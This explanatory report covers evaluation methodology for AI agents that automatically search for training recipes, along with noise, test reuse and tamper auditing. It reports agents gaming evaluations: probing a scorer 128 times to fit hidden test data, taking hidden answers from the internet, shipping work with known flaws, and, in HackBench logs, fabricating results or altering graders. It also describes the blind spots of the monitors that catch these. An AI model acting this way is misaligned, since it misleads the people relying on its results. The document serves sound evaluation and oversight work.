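When a Python program crashes, it prints the chain of function calls that led to the error. The chain often runs from the training script into a library, so its last line may be in code that the agent can't edit. Ning and colleagues give the next agent the deepest exception, which identifies the problem, and the deepest line within the training script, which shows where in the editable code the problem arose.

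For a missed gate, the size of the shortfall helps an agent decide whether to repair the recipe or abandon it. CIFAR-10 trial 060 missed by only 0.00044, and a later trial passed with a single change to its learning-rate schedule.

Detailed feedback on accuracy can let an agent tune its recipe to the hidden test data, a risk that feedback on byte counts and times doesn't carry. In one of Fei's runs, an agent called the scoring service 128 times while searching for the decision thresholds that gave the best accuracy on that data. Each reply revealed a little about the answers. A recipe tuned this way may do worse on new images, whereas a recipe that fits under a size cap still fits no matter how many attempts it took.

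Agents also need to find old failures without reading hundreds of rows. At the start of each session, the Carnegie Mellon harness shows the leading trials, a summary of earlier hypotheses and the ten most recent results. It also shows a short list of ideas that agents in the same role have tried without success. If that role's last five trials all changed the score by less than 0.0005, the harness warns the agent that its line of work may be exhausted. Agents also consulted the shared record on their own. In the Parameter Golf run, 57.9 percent of the shell commands that Ning and colleagues could analyze targeted its files.

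None of this guarantees that an agent will act on what it reads. In a separate single-agent run, 32 of 200 trials crashed before launch because of edits to the same group of coefficients. Fei and colleagues also found that in 82.5 percent of runs, an agent reviewing its own paper identified a serious flaw and then delivered the work without fixing it. A status assigned from outside the agent at least limits the damage, because a trial that breaks a rule can't become the new best however the agent responds.

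### Trial 587 and its repair

Trial 587 has the most complete repair in the Parameter Golf record. The trial added the z-loss to test-time training only, so the change used none of the 600 seconds available for the main training run. It scored 1.072431 bits per byte, but its packed file was 2,056 bytes over the cap.

The 2,056-byte excess was about 0.013 percent of the allowed size, and there were two obvious ways to remove it. Rounding the weights more coarsely would shrink the largest part of the file but could make the model worse. Shortening the source code would leave the trained model unchanged. The script was only about 42,000 bytes before compression at the start of the search, so shortening it could plausibly save 2,056 bytes but never 100,000. An agent that knew only that the file was "too large" could not have known which to choose.

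In trial 596, the agent kept the z-loss and made room for it by shrinking the source code. The packing program already strips comments, so the agent had to make the working code more compact. The new file was 15,995,930 bytes, which left 4,070 to spare. It was 6,126 bytes smaller than the file from trial 587, although part of the difference may have come from the weights, whose compressed size changes from run to run.

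The trial scored 1.072251, an improvement of 0.00018, and became the new best. Two runs of the same recipe also differ a little, so this improvement doesn't show that shorter code made a better model. Later agents built on this version. Trials 746 and 750 improved the score to its final value of 1.072210, so the 304 trials after the repair gained only another 0.00004.

### The same search without the record

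To measure how much agents gain from earlier results, Ning and colleagues reran Parameter Golf with the shared record hidden. They removed the summaries from the opening message, disabled the tools for reading earlier versions of the code, and blocked shell commands that would open the record's files. The agents kept their roles, background documents, and the current best recipe's code and score. Ning and colleagues compared 200 trials without the record to the first 200 trials of the main run, which had it.

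Two more runs of 200 trials varied how the agents were organized. One used ten agents with identical instructions, and the other used a single agent with no assigned specialty.

| Agents | Improvements | Best score | Trials over the evaluation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the record | 16 | 1.073142 | 19.0% |
| Ten specialists without the record | 3 | 1.077413 | 61.5% |
| Ten identical agents | 10 | 1.074495 | 59.0% |
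| One generalist | 14 | 1.075384 | Not reported |

Without the record, the specialists reduced bits per byte by less than half as much as they did with it. They found their last improvement in trial 75 and then submitted 125 more trials without another. Trials that exceeded the evaluation limit took up to 2.7 GPU-hours each. The 123 such trials in this run used roughly 330 GPU-hours, compared with about 100 for the 38 in the run with the record.

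Ning and colleagues attribute the overruns to the best recipe, which already took close to 600 seconds to evaluate. Agents with the record could see this in the list of recent trials, but agents without it saw the code and the score with no timing, so they kept adding work to a stage that had no time left.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the ten identical agents exceeded the limit almost as often even though they had the record. Ning and colleagues credit the division into roles with keeping the specialists within the limits, and the record with much of the increase in improvements. The experiment also can't show whether the agents needed the whole record or just one fact from it. Adding the best recipe's evaluation time to the line that gives its score might have prevented many of the overruns with almost no extra work, but nobody tested this.

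Each condition also had only one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a version of SWE-bench and found that the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Those agents worked on separate tasks, whereas in a search every trial builds on earlier ones, so a chance event near the beginning can affect everything after it. For instance, if an early improvement happens to use up nearly all of the evaluation time, most later edits will risk an overrun. The 200 trials in a run are therefore not independent evidence. A difference of 16 improvements to 3 probably reflects a real benefit from the record, but only repeated searches could show how large the benefit usually is.

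### Running out of budget

Many evaluations of agents don't distinguish a run that failed from one that reached its limit. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. They tested agent safety, such as whether agents overstep their permissions or stop when a task is impossible, so they are not a sample of research benchmarks. Only ten clearly separated an exhausted budget from failure, and another ten did so in part. In 79, the two were merged. (The question didn't apply to two evaluations, and Bouke couldn't settle it for one.)

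The 79 includes papers that never mention the distinction, some of which may have separate records that were never published. Counting the partial and undetermined cases as merged would raise the 79 to 90. The coding also depended partly on judgment. A second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first reader 73 to 77 percent of the time on questions of this kind.

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks on each of two benchmarks, A and B. On A, it gave 50 wrong answers and ran out of time on 10 tasks, while on B it gave 10 wrong answers and ran out of time on 50. More time might greatly improve the result on B but could make little difference on A. Statisticians call the unfinished runs censored, because we know that the agent had not succeeded by the time limit but not what it would have done next.

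Bouke recommends that evaluations report the share of runs that exhausted their budget, the budget's size and unit, and whether the agent knew about it. Ninety of the 102 evaluations did not report whether the agent knew, although an agent that knows it has three attempts left may behave differently from one that doesn't.

Automated searches for training recipes have at least two kinds of budget, and the Carnegie Mellon labels cover only one, the 600-second limits. These limits are part of the task, so a recipe that needs 601 seconds to evaluate breaks a rule. The agent's session has a separate limit of 200 turns. The harness writes a row only when an agent submits a trial, so a session that used all its turns without submitting one would leave no row. The 1,197 trials therefore can't show whether or how often this happened.

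By default, the harness also stops the whole search after 48 hours, or after four hours without a new best score. The record should state which limit ended the search. Stopping after four hours without progress suggests that the agents may have run out of ideas. A search that reaches 48 hours had found an improvement within its last four hours, so it might have found more with more time.

Fei and colleagues found that the agent gave up too early in 16.1 percent of runs, but they acknowledge that some agents may have stopped because resources were short. All the runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, and the researchers did not compare the failures with the remaining budget. Execution faults, such as unhandled errors and numerical overflows, appeared in 25.8 percent of runs, and broken or missing deliverables in 25.1 percent. One run can have several of these faults.

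A program can also finish normally without delivering anything. In one of Fei's runs, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had to estimate heart function from ultrasound recordings. It chose a sound method, measured the training speed carefully and started the training in the background. It then ended its turn, expecting the software to wake it later, but the session closed and the container shut down before the training finished. The recorded status was "success" because the main process had exited without an error, but the training log was empty and the agent had submitted no predictions. A harness that checked for a prediction file before accepting that status would have caught the failure.

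## Telling a real gain from a lucky run

A recipe can pass every legality check and set a new best score on a protected evaluator without being better than the recipe it replaced. The same code scores slightly differently each time it runs, so if the recorded best comes from one ordinary run, an agent that resubmits the recipe unchanged has about an even chance of beating it.

Fixing the seed removes only part of this variation. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares repeated training runs of one image classifier with the same seed and with different seeds. With the same seed, the standard deviation of accuracy (how far runs typically fall from their average) was still 74 percent of what it was with different seeds, because GPU calculations don't give identical results every time.

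An agent can waste hours trying to match a lucky score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was choosing training data to improve a language model's ability to follow instructions. Its second round scored 0.52 on a 50-question test, and the agent spent the next six rounds, each with at least 20 minutes of GPU training, trying to match that score. On a test of 50 questions, a score near one half typically differs from the true average by about 7 percentage points (the standard error). The rounds before and after scored 0.44 and 0.42, so luck could easily explain the 0.52. The agent's evaluation script had also been returning stored results from earlier runs, which made some rounds look better or worse than they were until the agent fixed it in round 3.

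### Three baselines

A gain is the difference between two measurements, so an error in the baseline carries over into every gain. Ning and colleagues set the baseline differently in each of their three tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Source of the baseline | What a gain over it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 1.0810 | Public leaderboard, not remeasured | The new recipe beat a published number |
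| NanoChat-D12 | 0.1618 | One run on the study's machines | A large gain is real, but its size is approximate |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 26.3560 s | Mean of ten runs under the search's own protocol | The size of the gain, with a margin of error |

For Parameter Golf, the harness kept the public score of 1.0810 as the starting score to beat, so that the result would refer to the contest's own target. If the machines running the harness were slightly faster than the contest's, the unmodified recipe would have scored below 1.0810, and the first agent to submit it with a harmless edit would have earned a "keep". On slower machines, the harness would have rejected small but real improvements.

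The published and remeasured times for the CIFAR-10 task differ by 3.5 percent, which gives some idea of how large such a mismatch can be. The whole Parameter Golf gain was 0.81 percent. Loss depends less directly on the machine than running time does, so the Parameter Golf error is probably much smaller than 3.5 percent. A 20-minute run of the starting recipe would have given a first estimate of that error. The mismatch doesn't affect comparisons among the study's own Parameter Golf searches, such as those with and without the shared record, because they all started from the same recipe and number.

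The NanoChat-D12 baseline was run on the same machines as the trials, which removes the mismatch. But it is a single run, which may have been lucky or unlucky. If the baseline's true average were 0.003 higher or lower, the reported gain of 38.7 percent would become about 36 or 41 percent. The improvement would still be clear, but the third digit of the reported figure means little.

Only the CIFAR-10 baseline can be compared closely with the trials, because it was measured the same way and its ten runs give an estimate of run-to-run variation.

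### Eight images in 100,000

By trial 060, the agents had shortened CIFAR-10 training from 45 epochs to 42 and raised the peak learning rate. The recipe took 25.1650 seconds but had a mean accuracy of 0.959560, so it failed the 0.96 gate. In trial 070, they changed only the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, cutting it from 10 percent of training to 5 percent. The new recipe took 25.1464 seconds and passed with a mean accuracy of 0.960080.

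Out of the 100,000 answers in ten runs, trial 060 was 44 correct answers short and trial 070 had eight to spare.

To judge these margins, we need to know how much the accuracy of one recipe varies between runs. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* reports 10,000 runs for each of six variants of a closely related recipe, with standard deviations between 0.116 and 0.157 percentage points. Three of the variants classify several shifted or mirrored copies of each test image, as the standard Airbench recipes do, and these had the lowest figures, 0.116 to 0.128. Taking 0.128, the standard error of a ten-run mean is

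0.128 / √10 ≈ 0.040 percentage points, or about 40 images in 100,000.

Trial 070 therefore passed by a fifth of a standard error. A recipe whose true accuracy is exactly 0.96 would pass half the time, and about one time in seven it would miss by as much as trial 060 did. The evidence that the shorter warmup helped is also weak, because the two trials differ by 52 images and the standard error of that difference is about 57.

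More runs would settle the question. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, use a standard formula for the number of runs needed per method to detect a true difference Δ four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level. For two fixed recipes with a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, it becomes

N = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

With σ at 0.128 and Δ at 0.052 percentage points, N is about 95 runs of each recipe, or 80 minutes on one GPU. Showing that trial 070 really averages more than 0.96 would take longer. If its true margin is eight images in 100,000, it would need roughly 700 runs, or about five hours, for an even chance of a significant result. Run counts this high aren't unusual for this family of recipes. The developer of Airbench used 1,000 runs to support a claim of 94.01 percent accuracy against a target of 94.

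The harness applied its rule correctly, because the rule concerns the mean of ten runs and trial 070's mean was above 0.96. But the pass makes it only slightly more likely than not that the recipe's true average is above 0.96. The time saving is more certain, since 42 epochs take less time than 45. However, the agents may have achieved part of that saving by giving up accuracy above the threshold, because an earlier version of the starting recipe averaged 96.05 percent.

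A stricter gate also needs more runs. To be 95 percent sure that no recipe with a true accuracy below 96 percent passes, an evaluator using ten runs per trial would have to require about 66 correct answers per 100,000 above the 96 percent mark. A sound recipe that averages 96.05 percent exceeds that mark by only 50, so it would fail about two times in three. With 100 runs per trial, the required margin falls to 21 per 100,000 and the same recipe would almost always pass. An evaluator could save time by using ten runs during the search and 100 for recipes that come close to the gate.

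### The best of many

A search also picks its winner after seeing the scores. If N recipes are equally good and each score has random noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score belongs to the luckiest recipe. On average, that score exceeds the recipe's true value by at most σ√(2 ln N). Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this bound is a good approximation only when N is large.

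| Number of equal recipes | Expected lead of the best | σ√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0σ | 1.7σ |
| 16 | 1.8σ | 2.4σ |
| 97 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 900 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |

For CIFAR-10 accuracy, σ is the 40 images calculated above, so the best of 97 equally accurate recipes would look about 100 images better than it is. If all 97 had a true accuracy of 0.9595, around ten would pass the gate.

In practice, candidates differ in quality, so luck explains only part of the winner's lead. In a simplified form of Hu and Tang's model, true quality has a standard deviation of s, the noise has a standard deviation of e, and the real share of the lead is s² / (s² + e²). Half the lead is real when true differences are as large as the noise, but only a tenth is real when they are a third as large. Selection therefore does the most damage late in a search, after the agents have found the big improvements and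 the remaining candidates barely differ.

Luck can also produce several "keeps". Suppose the starting recipe and 900 edited versions are all equally good. The first edited version has a one-in-two chance of setting a new best, the next a one-in-three chance, and so on. These chances add up to about six, which is the average number of keeps to expect from luck alone. For 200 trials the sum is about five, and the NanoChat-D12 run produced five.

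The sizes of the gains are better evidence than their number. In NanoChat-D12, agents made the attention code faster and spent the saved time on more training data, which raised the score from 0.1695 to 0.2029. A jump that large with a clear cause is unlikely to be noise. The last "keep" raised the score only from 0.2241 to 0.2244, which could easily be luck.

Parameter Golf produced 36 "keeps", far more than six, and a total gain of 0.0088 bits per byte. Selection alone could explain that total only if single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.0027. Ning and colleagues report no repeat runs that would let us estimate the actual standard deviation. It is probably much lower, since the harness tells agents that a line of work may be exhausted when its changes stay below 0.0005. The agents very likely improved the recipe, subject to the doubt about the baseline. The order of the last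 few recipes is less certain, because trials 746 and 750 became the best by only 0.000005 and 0.000036, and a rerun could reverse either result.

### Keeping a change and claiming a record

The Carnegie Mellon harness keeps any valid improvement, however small, but Parameter Golf requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The p-value requirement means that if the true improvement were only 0.005 nats, results this good would occur less than one time in a hundred.

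If the threshold refers to loss per token and a token covers about four bytes, 0.005 nats is 0.0018 bits per byte. If it refers to loss per byte, 0.005 nats is 0.0072 bits per byte. The 36 "keeps" gained 0.00024 on average, well below either figure. The total gain of 0.0088 exceeds both, but a single run of the final recipe can't meet the requirement for statistical evidence.

Under this rule, entrants with more runs can qualify with a smaller margin. If the old record is treated as exact, an entrant with three runs has to clear the threshold by about four times the standard deviation among those runs. With ten runs, 0.9 times is enough. The contest does not require statistical evidence for entries that only make the software faster and leave the machine learning unchanged. The NanoGPT speedrun track that Prime Intellect entered with its agents also has a statistical noise floor, to stop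 entrants from searching for lucky seeds.

Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that the Carnegie Mellon harness did not need a similar threshold for every "keep". They had small language models rewrite their own instructions in rounds. Each round produced four candidates, and the basic rule kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

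Scores on the small selection set were much too high. With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one set of runs with 16 questions, a newer model started from an already competent instruction. The reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on the separate questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

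Yet stricter rules didn't lead to better final instructions. One rule picked a winner on half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. That rule ended 1.6 points below the basic rule on average, a difference that could be chance. A conventional significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the task with the most room for improvement, because it rejected many changes that would have helped. Hu and Tang edited instructions rather than training code, so the result may not carry over to recipes. But it suggests that a search can reasonably keep small, uncertain gains, as long as nobody reports the search score as the result.

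A lucky "keep" still does some harm inside the search, because its inflated score becomes the number to beat and the harness may discard a later recipe that is better. Occasionally rerunning the current best recipe and replacing its score with the new average would bring that number closer to the recipe's true performance.

Noise can also make selection almost useless. Zeng and colleagues tested 100 sets of written instructions for agents on Terminal-Bench, where the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. When they compared two sets using one attempt per task with each, the higher score identified the better set 49.7 percent of the time. The agents had proposed better sets, but the scores were too noisy to identify them reliably.

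A fault in the evaluator can produce a large, repeatable gain that passes a significance test but isn't genuine. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains on 12 benchmarks and found that many came from shortcuts, such as learning the one answer format that a grader accepted. After they repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

### Looking at one test set hundreds of times

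All three Carnegie Mellon tasks compute the final score on the same data that guided the search. Even if agents never see the answers, each "keep" decision favors changes that happen to suit those images or passages. After hundreds of decisions, the chosen recipe may do better on that data than on new data.

The choice of seed is a simple case. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each, and found it surprisingly easy to find one that did far better or worse than average. But most of a lucky seed's advantage is specific to the test set and would not carry over to new images. For the standard Airbench recipe with a 94 percent target, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 0.128 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, compared with an estimated 0.029 points on an unlimited supply of new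 images.

The damage from reusing a test set depends partly on the set's size, and researchers can mistake noise for overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in machine-learning competitions. In earlier systems, results had peaked and then declined as the search went on, and researchers had blamed the decline on overfitting to the validation data. The team, based mainly at Meta, split the labeled data into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for scoring candidates during the search and 10 percent for choosing the final winner. The agents saw only their scores on the search portion, never its labels.

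The decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the system ranked 18.4 percentile points higher than a version whose agents measured their own results on changing splits of the data. Choosing the winner on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, which would be surprising if the agents had overfitted the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame the earlier decline on inconsistent, noisy evaluation, though they warn that true overfitting could still appear with more computing time.

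Two methods from 2015 limit what a search can learn from a test set. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for competition leaderboards, works as follows:

1. The organizer stores the participant's best score so far and sets a minimum step.
2. If a new submission beats the stored score by more than the step, the organizer stores and announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
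3. Otherwise, the organizer announces the old score again.

A participant can't add up many tiny, lucky gains, because a submission that doesn't improve the score by the required step reveals almost nothing. But participants can get around this by opening more accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents that share a record should therefore count as one participant.

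*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyzes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, which scores each candidate on data the researcher can use freely and on a hidden set. If the two scores roughly agree, the researcher gets back only the score on the open data. If they differ by more than a threshold, which varies slightly at random, the researcher gets the hidden score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. The researcher therefore learns about the hidden set mainly when a candidate has overfitted the open data.

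Both methods fit poorly with the way the Carnegie Mellon agents worked. Under the Ladder, an agent would never have learned that trial 060 missed the gate by 0.00044, and that near miss prompted trial 070. The theoretical guarantees are also loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the Ladder's error bound for one account and 10,000 test images is about 0.05, more than the distance between 0.96 and a perfect score. Neither method averages out the randomness of training, and a larger test set can't remove it either. Both methods suit a second layer of checking, where the harness gives agents full details on the search data and only occasional results from a hidden set.

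### Finalists on fresh data

A simpler remedy is to let the search finish, freeze a few of the best recipes and run them again with new seeds. The new scores have no selection bias because the evaluator chose the recipes before these runs. The average must exclude the original scores. If the evaluator then uses the new scores to pick the best finalist, a smaller selection bias returns, so the reported result should come from another set of runs or from a test set that nobody has used before.

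An apparent gain can disappear on new seeds. An automated search for better board-game strategies found a change that led by 0.84 points on three groups of seeds, with a 95 percent interval from −5.17 to 6.84. Its developers ran more tests before adopting the change, and on 12 new seeds the result was −0.35, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.39.

Some of the Carnegie Mellon researchers added a final test in a later study, *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026). They had agents improve programs that predict ten properties of materials, such as stiffness. In separate searches, the agents changed the input features, the model, the representation of the chemical elements or, for some tasks, the training data. Each candidate's score during the search was an average over five divisions of the data. After 701 attempts, the researchers froze the winning code from each search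 and tested it once on data that had played no part in any decision.

On nine of the ten properties, the option that looked best during the search was also best on the new data. Random matching would have produced about 2.3 such agreements. The tenth property had only 128 test cases, and a change that had reduced its error by 9.5 percent during the search increased it by 2.3 percent on the new data. Excluding one tie, 89.3 percent of all pairs of options kept their order. In the group of tasks that included crystal structure, the best new representation had an average gain of 1.4 percent during the search and a loss of 3.0 percent afterward.

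This is encouraging for searches that average over several divisions of the data, but many of the confirmed gains were large, up to 48 percent. The Parameter Golf gain of 0.81 percent and the CIFAR-10 gain of 4.59 percent are closer in size to the gains that reversed. Percentages from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, because each gain has to be judged relative to its noise.

Results were less favorable in economics. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapted Karpathy's *autoresearch* to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, so the agents could not have found it in their files. Shin then scored each search's winner once on this data. The table compares each winner's forecast error with that of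 a simple average of the forecasts.

| Search | Error on the search data | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −14.2% | −5.5% |
| Run 2 | −49.0% | −18.9% |
| Run 3 | −19.2% | +8.9% |

All three gains shrank, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. The search scores didn't predict Run 3's poor result, since its score had been better than Run 1's. The later data covers only 36 quarters, so even Run 2's lead isn't statistically significant. Shin also notes that the language model's training data may have included information about the later period.

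If a completely new test set is too expensive, a small set of unused questions still helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that they had never used for selection, at a tenth of the cost of the search. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

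For training recipes, the check would take much less compute than the search. Ten runs each of the first and last Parameter Golf recipes, on the same machines and with new seeds, would take at most 53 GPU-hours, while the 900 trials could have used up to 2,400. Runs of the two recipes should alternate on each machine, so that a slow machine or a software update affects both equally. New web text for the final test is easy to find, but CIFAR-10 has no ready supply of new images. A group that wants an untouched test for CIFAR-10 has to set aside some of the 50,000 training images before the search starts and measure a new baseline without them.

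## Checking the evaluator and the record for tampering

Tampering means changing how a result is measured or recorded, or using answers the agent was not supposed to have. Rerunning a recipe with new seeds can expose a lucky score, but it won't expose a false one if the rerun uses scoring code that the agent has altered. Locked files and sandboxes make tampering harder, but a laboratory still has to check that they worked.

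### Five checks, cheapest first

The costs below are for one Parameter Golf trial, which itself takes up to 2.7 GPU-hours.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the evaluator's files with their fixed versions | Seconds | Any change to those files |
| List the edits that touch scoring code | Seconds, plus reading time | Changes to scoring code inside files the agent may edit |
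| Recompute the score from the artifact | Up to 1.3 GPU-hours | A reported score that the model doesn't earn |
| Rerun on new data | Up to 1.3 GPU-hours, or 2.7 with retraining | A score that depends on leaked test data |
| Read the full log of the agent's actions | A few dollars for a language model, then a person's time | How the agent got its result |

For the first check, the evaluator computes a hash of each of its files before the search. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. Comparing hashes before and after every trial shows whether the files have changed, as long as the agent can't alter the stored hashes.

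The second check is needed because scoring code sometimes sits in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, as in the original Parameter Golf script. A program can list the edits near that code, but somebody has to read them to decide whether they are legitimate.

Recomputing the score requires a clean copy of the scorer and the trained model. A mismatch with the reported score is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering. Atinafu and Cohen, who compared locked and unlocked evaluators, also ran a control program that changed nothing. In 11 of its 240 unprotected runs, the reported and recomputed scores still differed. Treating every mismatch as tampering would have produced false alarms in about 5 percent of those runs. They required further evidence, such as a changed evaluator hash or a logged read of test data, before calling a mismatch tampering, and labeled the other mismatches inconclusive.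 Under that rule, they had no false alarms in 960 control runs.

The fourth check uses new data because even a clean scorer can't detect memorized test answers. This check isn't possible for some tasks, because the agent submits answers rather than a model that could be run on new data. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task that required matching records belonging to the same entity. One agent built a matching method from the data it had been given. The other found the hidden answers online and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks, and nothing in the second agent's file showed where its answers had come from, so the two runs could be told apart only by reading the log.

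### The Carnegie Mellon audit

Ning and colleagues used the second check. In the recorded edits for NanoChat-D12, they found changes to model, training, data, optimizer and experiment files, but none to the sensitive evaluator or parser files. For CIFAR-10 Airbench96, every visible edit was to airbench96.py, not to the timing classifier or the results parser.

The Parameter Golf run recorded events in an older format, so the researchers relied on inspecting archived snapshots of its code. They don't report how many snapshots they inspected or how many edits to scoring code, if any, they found. Any such edits would need careful reading, because some agents were assigned to work on evaluation. Outsiders can repeat the inspection for the 36 improvements, whose code is public, but not for the other 864 trials.

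A list of file names also doesn't show what changed within each file. An edit to airbench96.py could skip redundant tests, as one legitimate gain did, or change how the recipe counts correct answers, and the list would look the same. An auditor has to read the code to tell the two apart, which would be quick for the four CIFAR-10 improvements.

If each of the 297 NanoChat and CIFAR trials had independently had a 1 percent chance of including an edit to a sensitive file, the audit would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such edit. Because the audit found none, the true rate was probably below 1 percent under those conditions. However, the trials weren't independent, since agents built on one another's code, and this estimate covers only edits that the audit could detect.

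The result also doesn't show that the protections made a difference. Ning and colleagues write that the audit supports protected measurement "as a design choice, not as an ablated mechanism". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, and they never ran a search with the scoring unprotected. The protections may have stopped agents from editing the scorer, or the agents might have left it alone anyway. Counting refused attempts would help separate these explanations. Atinafu and Cohen, for example, recorded blocked reads of test data separately from successful ones. A direct test would run the same search with an editable scorer while a hidden clean copy recorded the true scores.

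### Is the record complete?

An agent or a faulty harness can also falsify results by changing the record or leaving something out of it. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry breaks the chain, but the chain stays intact if the program never records an event.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A log kept outside the agent's harness revealed all of them, while a hash-chained log that the harness kept about itself revealed none.

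The Carnegie Mellon agents can't write to the results file, so they can't alter its rows, but errors in the harness could still make those rows wrong. A laboratory could compare the file with the GPU cluster's own job list, since every trial that reached a GPU should appear in both. Trials that failed before launch would appear only in the results file.

### One command among hundreds

The log of a long session can be longer than a novel, so laboratories increasingly use language models to read it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench in October to measure how well this works. The team, based mainly at Meta, collected 169 logs from 13 machine-learning research tasks. Each log contains at least one command the agent used to cheat, for example by fabricating results, altering the grader, using test labels or omitting bad outcomes. A monitor has to identify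 the exact commands. The median log has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was used to cheat.

In 41 of the logs, the agents had cheated without help from the researchers. For the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into the log of a real run and changed the later output to match. Two other models audited the insertions, and people settled the cases where those two models disagreed.

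Li and colleagues score monitors by precision, recall and F1. Suppose a log contains four offending commands, and a monitor flags five commands, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are real offenses, here 3/5 or 60 percent. Recall is the share of real offenses that the monitor flagged, here 3/4 or 75 percent. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

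In this example it is 67 percent. Flagging every command in a log of 264 with four offenses would give perfect recall but a precision of 1.5 percent and an F1 of 3 percent.

| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

These are the three best of the eight models and the worst. The best F1 is lower than both the precision and the recall beside it because of how the figures are averaged. Li and colleagues compute all three for each log and then average them over the 169 logs. If a monitor had 100 percent precision and 25 percent recall on one log, and the reverse on another, its average precision and recall would both be 62.5 percent, but its F1 would be 40 percent on each log and on average.

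An F1 of 65 percent is also less bad than it sounds for a reviewer who only needs to know where to look. If a log has one offending command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, F1 is 67 percent, but the reviewer has only two commands to read. Missed offenses matter more, and even the best monitor missed over a quarter of the offenses in an average log.

Laboratories can't use HackBench to measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent, because every log in it contains an offense. Its naturally occurring cases may also be easier than average to find, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates for human review and the collection excludes any offense that the model missed.

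### Honest runs and unfamiliar tricks

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) did include honest examples in *RH-Detect*. They put 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets into one format and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen case of reward hacking a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a shared cutoff, the detectors wrongly flagged between 2.2 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3 percent (GPT-5 Nano) of honest examples.

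Results were worse on material that resembles research logs. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long sessions with tools than on the other four datasets. Those two datasets differ from the rest in several ways, so length may not be the only cause. Quan and colleagues also left out anything over 32,000 tokens, a limit that would exclude most of the logs in HackBench.

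Training a detector on some datasets didn't reliably help it with others. In six tests, each with a different dataset held back, training a small Qwen model raised its average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC fell by 0.14 on one held-back dataset. A laboratory should therefore test its monitor on logs from its own tasks, including logs of runs where the agent behaved honestly.

Honest failures deserve particular attention in such a test, since most trials in a search for recipes fail or improve nothing. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave a small agent an office task in which its visible score could exceed its real progress because of either manipulation or ordinary mistakes. The agent attempted manipulation in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35.

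| Monitor | Manipulation caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Rewording the small model's prompt mostly replaced missed cases with false alarms. The fixed rules did best, but they had a large advantage because they used the same definitions of manipulation that Kezendirane used to label the runs.

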